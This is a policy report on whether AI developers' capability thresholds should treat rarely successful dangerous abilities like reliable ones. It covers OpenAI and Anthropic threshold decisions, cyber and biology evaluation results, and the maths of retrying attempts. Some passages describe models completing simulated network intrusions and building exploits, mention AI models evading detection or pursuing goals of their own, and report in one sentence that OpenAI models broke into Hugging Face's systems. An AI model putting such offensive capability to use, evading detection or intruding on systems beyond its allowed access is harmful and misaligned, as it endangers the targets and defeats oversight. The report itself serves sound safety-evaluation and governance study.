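# Should unreliable dangerous capabilities trigger the same safeguards as reliable ones?

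## What are capability thresholds, and in what ways can a capability be unreliable?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which an AI developer plans to guard a model more strongly against misuse and theft. Thresholds usually concern what a model can do, but it is unclear what "can" means when a model succeeds only occasionally. Suppose a model working alone breaks into a well-protected test network in one try out of twenty. In the other nineteen, it reaches a dead end or misreads an error message and never recovers. A company that wanted to hire the model out as a security tester would find it nearly useless. A criminal who needs to get into only one network, and can let the model run all week, might still find it useful. The developer has to decide whether to guard this model as heavily as one that gets in every time.

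### From a test result to safeguards

Developers state their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable general models.) Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes what the frameworks have in common. Most of the thresholds concern help with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks, or AI research that runs without people.

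Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, says the company then committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and protections. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, still maps thresholds to protections, but it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations on its own. GovAI describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

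OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how test results lead to a decision. The company first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. If the panel decides the model has crossed the threshold, staff identify the ways severe harm could occur and match safeguards to each, and the panel judges whether these reduce the risk enough. Company leadership makes the final decision. No score settles the matter by itself, so people have to judge what a success rate of 5% means.

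OpenAI's safety rules of April 2025 define two capability levels. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before release. A Critical capability opens a qualitatively new route to severe harm and requires safeguards during development as well. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is now revising these rules.

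Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or theft of a model. The model can refuse a request, or a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers) can block it. The developer can also monitor accounts or reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users. A thief who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without any of these protections, so securing the weights is a separate kind of safeguard.

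In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, the company announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold. The safeguards it listed included stronger refusals and a broader range of refusals for accounts that look risky. In a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, and the broader refusals presumably turn away some people with honest purposes.

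Developers sometimes apply a threshold's safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, a practice called precautionary activation in this report. OpenAI says that in June 2025, as its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it began strengthening safeguards and security controls.

### What the model adds

A model that recites a chemistry textbook gives a chemistry student little that a library does not, so misuse thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its High biological threshold. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold.

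Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

They recommend a study that compares people using ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The results with the model are divided by the results without it, and a ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have.

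Because U is a ratio, the same absolute gain produces a larger U when success was rare to begin with. In an invented example, novices succeed at a task in 1 of 100 tries alone and 5 of 100 with a model. U is then 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect. If specialists go from 50 successes per 100 tries to 54, the model has also added four successes, but U is only 1.08. A model whose users still fail 95% of the time can therefore produce a large uplift or almost none, depending on how often they succeeded without it.

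The success rate per attempt, p, is the probability that one independent try at a task succeeds; in the opening example it is 0.05. A measured success rate also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts, to bring out everything a model can do. Evaluators often test a version that rarely refuses because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, ordinary safety training can mask abilities that even an attacker with modest resources could recover. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an Anthropic model whose results were still improving at the largest computing budget the evaluators allowed. OpenAI accordingly treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

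Tests can also overstate a capability, because test environments are often easier than real conditions. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and biology studies give participants a laboratory and a clear goal. A measured success rate of one in twenty may overstate how often the whole undertaking would work, even if it understates what a determined user could get from the model.

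The usefulness of an unreliable capability also depends on whether the user can recognize a success. A check is any test a user applies to decide whether an output is correct, from running a program to doing an experiment. If a model gives twenty answers and only one is right, a user with a quick, inexpensive check can find it and lose little but time on the other nineteen, while a user without such a check can't tell which answer is right.

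### Five kinds of unreliability

"One in twenty" is an average that quite different patterns of failure can produce. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

Most people think of unreliability as random failure on the same task. A model that tries the same sudoku ten times might solve it six times and fail four times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines chance in the model's output and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run as possible sources of such variation in agents that operate ordinary computer software. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency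 of outcome across all 15 models, even with the randomness setting at zero wherever a model allowed it. Retrying helps against this kind of failure, and evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Their measure of consistency shows how much a customer's idea of reliability can differ from a safety evaluator's. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the model's probability of success. The score is 0 when a model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so it is 0.81 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. That is sensible for a buyer who wants to know what to expect and can avoid a tool that nearly always fails. On a dangerous task, however, the rare success is the concern, and the score rates a model that succeeds one time in twenty as equally consistent with one that almost always succeeds.

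A model may instead succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. For example, it might translate every French letter correctly and every Basque letter wrongly. Suppose two models each average 5% across twenty tasks. One might have a 5% chance of success on each task, while the other always succeeds on one task and never on the remaining nineteen. Retrying doesn't help the second model on any of the tasks. If the one task it can do is the dangerous one, the average is badly misleading.

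Real models mix the two patterns. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeated runs of a mid-range model, chosen partly because it was unreliable, on 32 harmless coding scenarios. The model passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found something similar across several agents. On 50 repeated tasks, results varied on between 18% and 46% of them depending on the agent, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average. A single overall percentage is therefore of limited use to a safety panel. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives a success rate of 39% on challenges it rates Hard. That figure alone could mean that the model solves each challenge about four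 times in ten, or that it solves about four in ten of the challenges every time. Irregular's count for a different set of challenges, 20 of 22 solved at least once, is more informative about what the model can solve, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

Errors can also build up over many steps. A model keeping a year's household accounts might make a mistake in March and carry the wrong balance through to December, even if it does nearly every sum correctly. This is one reason evaluators tie reliability to task length. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a deliberately small computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The same model would do better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, so calling a model "reliable" means little without specifying the task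 length. These limits are rising quickly. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set every time, and each was estimated to take eight hours or more.

Some failures are hard to detect. A model asked for ten books on the history of bridges might list nine real ones and one that doesn't exist, with a publisher and a date like the rest. A program that crashes is easy to discard, but plausible answers with hidden errors are harder to deal with, and the model may be little help in finding them. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then checked whether the ratings separated successes from failures. On simulated customer service, the ratings generally did this better in newer models. On a broader set of assistant tasks, they had not improved noticeably, and in some of the latest models they had got worse.

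Finally, success may depend on the user's skill. An experienced gardener who describes the soil, light and watering gets the right diagnosis for a yellowing tomato plant, while a beginner who asks only why the leaves are yellow gets eleven possible causes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists user expertise, prompts, tools and time among the things that change a model's performance. In such cases, p describes the person and the model together. It can also rise without any change to the model, because people learn through training and repeated use, and Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to account for this.

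One failed attempt may show several of these patterns. For example, a random slip early in a long task can lead to an answer that only an expert would recognize as wrong.

### Unreliable and partial

An unreliable capability sometimes covers all the steps of a task, whereas a partial one always covers some of them and leaves the rest to the user. People sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

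An average can blur this badly. AISI built a simulated attack on a small company network with 32 steps, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In its April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Six more steps looks like moderate progress along the same road. But Mythos Preview went from start to finish in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so even once. In those three runs nobody had to supply a missing piece. (Opus 4.6 is not a pure case of partial capability either, since an average of 16 need not mean the same 16 steps each time.)

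CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate that a person reaches by ladder. The person's existing money, skill, equipment and contacts form the lower part of the ladder, and AI adds rungs. With a partial capability, the same rungs are missing every time, so the risk depends on who already has them. A trained team may reach the gate with help that would get a novice only halfway. Frontier Model Forum adds that a second model might fill the gap if it is good at what the first one cannot do. With an unreliable capability, the ladder is sometimes complete even for a novice, so the risk depends more on how many attempts the novice can make and whether they can recognize the one that worked.

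The developer of the one-in-twenty model could apply the same safeguards as for a model that succeeds every time, or lighter ones, on the view that rare success means less risk. It could also apply the same safeguards at a different time, either later, once the success rate has risen, or earlier, before anyone is certain that the model has crossed the threshold. The choice of timing depends partly on how long a capability stays unreliable, and in cyber that period has sometimes been short. By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same 32-step attack, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on a much harder simulated network, while both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every run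 they completed.

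## Do today's thresholds require a dangerous capability to be reliable?

Almost all of today's thresholds describe something a model can do, or can help a person do, without giving a success rate. This wording gives little support to the common reading that thresholds assume dependable help, and that a model that succeeds one time in twenty therefore cannot have crossed one. Reliability still matters a good deal in practice, but mostly later, when staff choose the tests and decide what a score means.

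### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Help can be significant without being reliable. For example, a mechanic whose guesses are right half the time would significantly help someone restoring an old car, as long as a wrong guess wasted only an afternoon.

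The protection Anthropic recommends at CB-1 fits this reading. Anthropic says developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. This standard is about likelihood, which can rise even if the model's help usually fails. In the earlier invented example, novices with a model failed 95 times out of 100, but they were five times as likely to succeed as without it.

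CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, can more easily be read as requiring reliability. It covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. With the model, the team could do everything from design to use, including verification and validation. A substitute for a specialist presumably has to be about as dependable as the specialist, and part of a specialist's job is to notice when a plan is wrong. A model that produces as many hopeless ideas as excellent ones might help such a team a great deal without replacing the person who can tell them apart. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model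 of concern" (Anthropic, 2026), but the revised text still doesn't specify a success rate.

Anthropic's recommendations for both thresholds use the word "reliably" to describe an attacker's success against the safeguards, rather than the model's dangerous capability. At CB-2, for instance, even a well-funded group should be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak" the model (trick it into giving help it should refuse).

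Some thresholds for AI research are more exact. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for its models to be able to replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost. This indirectly requires reliability, because failed attempts cost money and a model that fails a hundred times for each usable result soon becomes too expensive. Similarly, one way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is a large speed-up in research that the company could sustain for several months. Neither company's biological thresholds include a comparable requirement.

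OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create" known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model. This threshold might not require reliable success, because OpenAI describes the risk behind it as a greater likelihood and frequency of attacks, which occasional success could also produce. However, "enables" sounds stronger than "significantly help" and could mean that a novice with the model would usually succeed.

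In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it could do by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to real attackers. OpenAI later brought in consistency through the idea of scaling. A model is Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

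In the definition, "many" refers to the number of systems a model can break into, not how often its attempts succeed. The definition doesn't exclude a model that eventually finds a way into many systems but fails nineteen times out of twenty on each. A model that could break into only one particular system would fall short, even if it succeeded every time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company prepared for regulators, explicitly mentions consistency. It is OpenAI's published framework under California's law and its summary for the EU Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The definition of its middle cyber tier closely matches that of High, and the examples listed beside it include a model that "demonstrates consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". The tiers for losing control of a model also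 refer to reliability, and one of them covers models that can "reliably evade detection". The biological tiers don't mention consistency or reliability, although the examples for the middle one include information that allows "accurate and successful troubleshooting".

The same document defines severe risk to include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that helped with one such attack after many failures would therefore meet the definition. The EU Code itself, published in July 2025, describes biological risk in terms of lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact, and it leaves developers to define their own tiers.

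The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to answering this question directly. It sets its misuse thresholds where a model's help leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so under this wording a capability that works one time in twenty counts for less than one that always works, but it can still cross the threshold if the possible harm is large enough.

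### How reliability enters through the tests

Someone still has to turn these phrases into tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies on written arguments about risk, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could therefore disagree about whether a model that succeeds 5% of the time has crossed them.

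Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, came closer to giving a number for reliability. It included a test of whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help, and a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in about one attempt in ten. A bar this low makes sense for a warning sign, because a developer wants to know about a dangerous ability while it is still weak, before better prompts or more training strengthen it.

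A year later, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy. One shortcoming it listed was evaluations that lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N", which means generating several answers and keeping the best one. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but it began tracking such gaps. Treating the omission as a shortcoming implies that a model's capability is what a user can get after several tries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only reliable capabilities count.

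### OpenAI's consistency test

OpenAI took a different view of cybersecurity in late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the reasoning in a safety report that accompanied a new coding model. The company had analyzed past cyber incidents in which attackers caused severe harm through either of the two High routes. In every case, it found, the attackers had needed three skills. They had to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from beginning to end, and operate consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI concluded that a model would need all three to be High. (Whether this also holds for an attacker who can simply run a model again is open to dispute.)

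OpenAI then used three tests and treated failed attempts differently in each. The first was a set of hacking challenges in which the model had to recover a hidden piece of text. The model tried each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. The second test, Cyber Range, put the model in simulated networks and gave it 16 attempts at each scenario. One success was enough for a pass, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On the third, CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and OpenAI used pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

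The model that succeeds one time in twenty would score 5% on pass@1 but about 46% on pass@12, if its attempts were independent. So even OpenAI's three-skill rule credited rare successes on the hacking challenges and the simulated networks. It required consistency only on CVE-Bench, whose flaws the company's experts considered relatively straightforward.

OpenAI cares whether a model succeeds on its first attempt because repeated attempts cost money and many defenders look for them, since a burst of failed break-ins is easier to notice than a single success. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better on CVE-Bench than earlier models but not well enough for OpenAI's High capability level. OpenAI wrote that "a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones," is incompatible with cyber operations on the scale that defines High.

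Inconsistency was not the only thing that kept this model below High. Its score on the hacking challenges was also too low, even with twelve attempts, and it failed the most sophisticated scenario in Cyber Range. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. The older GPT-5 had solved two more of the medium challenges and one of the hard ones. Irregular concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was not High. But it also suggested exploring whether OpenAI should consider routes to cyber harm beyond the two in its definition, so the group was not entirely sure that the definition covered everything that mattered.

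Pass@1 is also an imperfect measure of consistency because, like any average, it can hide predictable failures. A model that solved 30 of OpenAI's 34 challenges every time and never solved the other four would score only 88%, even though it would be completely consistent and an attacker who knew which flaws it could handle could depend on it.

The next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is a clearer case. OpenAI says it was stronger than earlier models but "did not meet the level of operational consistency required for High". It scored 87% on CVE-Bench. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90% in February 2026 and became the first model to pass all of OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

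The gap of three percentage points is small, about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each), and OpenAI described the two models' performance on this test as comparable. They were level on the hacking challenges. The large change was in Cyber Range, where GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. A single success in 16 attempts was enough to pass, so the improvement mostly shows that the new model could do more things at least once. OpenAI did see signs of greater steadiness within the runs, including one scenario in which the model kept an attack going over an unstable connection. Still, consistency seems to have distinguished the two models less than the rule would suggest.

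### Treating a model as High without being sure

GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, but OpenAI regarded strong results on them as necessary but not sufficient to show that a model was High. The test networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, and CVE-Bench covered only web applications. Irregular also ran longer attack scenarios that test planning and recovery from setbacks, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them, which was evidence against its being High. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out that it was.

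OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes precautionary activation as a general practice. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can help rule out a capability, but passing them does not establish that the model has it.

Failing any of the three tests therefore ruled out a High rating, but passing all of them did not guarantee one. When a model is inconsistent, such a rule resolves the doubt in favor of a lower rating. That fits poorly with OpenAI's own view that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If better tools or prompts could bring out more ability, they could presumably bring out more consistency too, so a score slightly below the passing mark is weak evidence that determined attackers would also find the model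 inconsistent.

Although OpenAI was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex was really High, it treated the model as High and activated the full safeguards for that level. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages and kept a running record of each account's risky behavior. Frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

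The consistency test stayed in use for a few more months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, included the hacking challenges, CVE-Bench and the simulated networks, as did the May card for the lighter GPT-5.5 Instant. Meanwhile, outside evaluators were reporting occasional success as a milestone. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

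### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's next cyber decision was about the higher level, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. The evidence was expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, and OpenAI published its conclusion within a day of reaching it.

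OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that a two-week pause had already interrupted some training of its latest models. The largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. This slowdown was also a response to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

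The framework's written rule was stricter. In 2025, OpenAI had committed to halt further development of a model with a Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after its new security requirements were in place. Four days later, having already borne much of the burden of precaution, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

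OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, sets out the evidence for the decision, and almost none of it concerns consistency. OpenAI had retired the hacking challenges and CVE-Bench because recent models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. The cyber assessment does not mention the three skills. Several of the new tests give full credit even when a model rarely succeeds. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, a flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100%, although OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the older flaws in training. For another test, which involves working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges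 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

The most direct evidence came from long laboratory runs against real software. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

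A success rate is hard to interpret here. Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), so a single run presumably contained many dead ends. The model may have failed repeatedly before its one success, but it did the retrying itself. OpenAI counted the outcome and did not report how often a similar run would succeed.

The phrase "many hardened" systems also left room for judgment. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult category. On the long attack scenarios that had defeated GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI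 classified Astra as Critical, although the 41% failure rate would have been a serious objection if OpenAI had applied its earlier remark about occasional mistakes.

OpenAI may not have changed its mind about consistency. It used the three-skill rule to interpret High, a level defined by the scaling of existing attacks. Critical concerns new kinds of attack, and a single one on an important system could be a catastrophe. The company has not publicly withdrawn the rule, and its framework for regulators still includes consistency among its examples. But the benchmark that measured consistency is gone, and OpenAI's most serious cyber classification so far did not depend on it.

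### Biological thresholds and expert scores

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution. It believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, particularly the practical knowledge that manuals leave out, and it uses four tests of that knowledge. For three of them, OpenAI sets the bar at the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test. For the fourth, which is multiple choice, the bar is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

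| Test | OpenAI's bar | Astra's score | Score with refusals treated as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The bars are surprisingly low for anyone who thinks of a threshold as a demand for dependable help. A model could pass the virology test while getting two-thirds of the questions wrong. The questions are hard, and a virology answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones, so most experts do worse than 31%. OpenAI is asking whether a model's advice is as good as a strong expert's, and on these questions strong experts are often wrong. (None of the scores is an estimate of how often a novice's whole project would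 work.)

Astra missed the bar for published protocols even with its refusals counted as correct, but OpenAI still treated it as High. In cybersecurity, failing one of three tests had been enough to keep earlier models below that level. One possible explanation is that OpenAI thought an attacker needed all three cyber skills, so a gap in any one would be a real obstacle. The four biology tests overlap much more, so a poor result on one is weaker evidence of whether the model could help a novice. OpenAI also thinks two of the four may have become too easy for recent models to be informative, and says laboratory studies with real participants might eventually change its conclusion.

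OpenAI also handles refusals cautiously, by assuming that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. That can't be quite right, but it avoids mistaking the effects of good safety training for a lack of knowledge. On the multiple-choice test, this adjustment moves Astra from well below the bar to well above it.

OpenAI's thresholds for the Critical level in biology have varied widely. In one test, the model had to identify which of five similar protein designs would bind to its target, and OpenAI treated a 30% success rate as a possible sign of Critical capability. In another, the model designed DNA sequences in competition with a free existing program, and the threshold was a 90% win rate. OpenAI reasoned that beating a simple, widely available tool some of the time would change little. It drew on a survey of 20 outside experts and its own staff's judgment to set both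 thresholds. Astra scored 0% on the first test and about 11% on the second, and OpenAI is now retiring both. Astra also fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this purpose, so OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical.

Required success rates of 30% and 90% for the same level suggest that they aren't based on a general idea of reliability. How worrying a success rate is depends on what people could already do and what a success would be worth to them. Doubts about reliability can also arise in individual cases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, recorded the first response to earn full credit on one of its tests of misuse-related skills. Its experts then questioned how efficient and reliable the proposed approach would be, which left the approach's practical value uncertain.

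### Anthropic's decisions on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision before OpenAI's cyber decisions. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had reserved for models able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

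The package is now Anthropic's standing response to CB-1. It includes classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls. Anthropic has promised to keep these measures at least as strong over time. For CB-2, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, chosen to cover the most likely routes to a novel weapon.

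In February 2026 Anthropic faced a similar problem with a threshold for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Because the company had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, it published one for Opus 4.6 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

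In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, partly because they made mistakes that take expertise to catch. This reason follows from the threshold's wording, because a model has not replaced a specialist if the team still needs one to find its errors. The argument would be much weaker at CB-1, where the model only has to help significantly and a novice may benefit from advice that is sometimes wrong.

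The models' unreliability affected how Anthropic classified them, but Anthropic applied expanded safeguards anyway. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had used inconsistency as a reason to keep a coding model below High, so the model was not required to have the safeguards for that level.

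## How much does retrying raise the chance of success?

When a model fails at random, enough attempts can make at least one success nearly certain, even if each attempt has only a few percent chance of succeeding.

### Independent attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p)², and k in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The user ends up with no success only if all k attempts fail, so

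pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 2%, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The user therefore gets at least one success about 87% of the time.

The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/p. To see why, call this number E. The user always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails, leaving an average of E more attempts to go. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. At p = 2% the average is 50 attempts, but 50 attempts produce at least one success only about 64% of the time. A user who wants a 95% chance of success has to plan for 149. The table gives other values from the same formulas.

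| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 2% | 50 | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 20 | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 20% | 5 | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is very small, doubling the number of attempts has almost the same effect as doubling p. A patient user can therefore make up for a lot of unreliability without any improvement in the model.

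Pass@k assumes that the user can recognize the attempt that worked, so it is an upper limit for anyone who can't.

### Why an average success rate misleads

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly after retries, as a larger version of the earlier invented example shows. Model A has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on every try. Model B always solves ten of the same tasks and never solves the other 90. Both average 10% on a single run. After ten tries at each task, A has solved about 65 tasks, because 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65, while B has still solved ten.

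B is the more dangerous model if the dangerous task is one of its ten, but A is more dangerous if the task is one of the other 90, because A's user needs only ten tries on average to succeed.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so evaluators have to use it on each task and then average the results. Applying it to the average success rate instead overstates the benefit of retrying, unless every task is equally hard for the model. Someone who made this mistake with B's average of 10% would predict that B solves 65% of the tasks after ten tries.

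Evaluators can tell the two kinds of model apart by running each task several times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) pairs pass@k, which measures whether retrying can produce a success, with the probability that all k attempts succeed, which measures whether success is repeatable. The second probability is p^k if the attempts are independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It would be 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

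Current models with nearly equal averages can differ a great deal in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 57.4%. But Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 17.6%. Astra is more like model B, since the tasks it never failed account for about four-fifths of its average. Kimi-K3 is more like model A. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, so someone who could keep retrying could get it to complete almost all of them.

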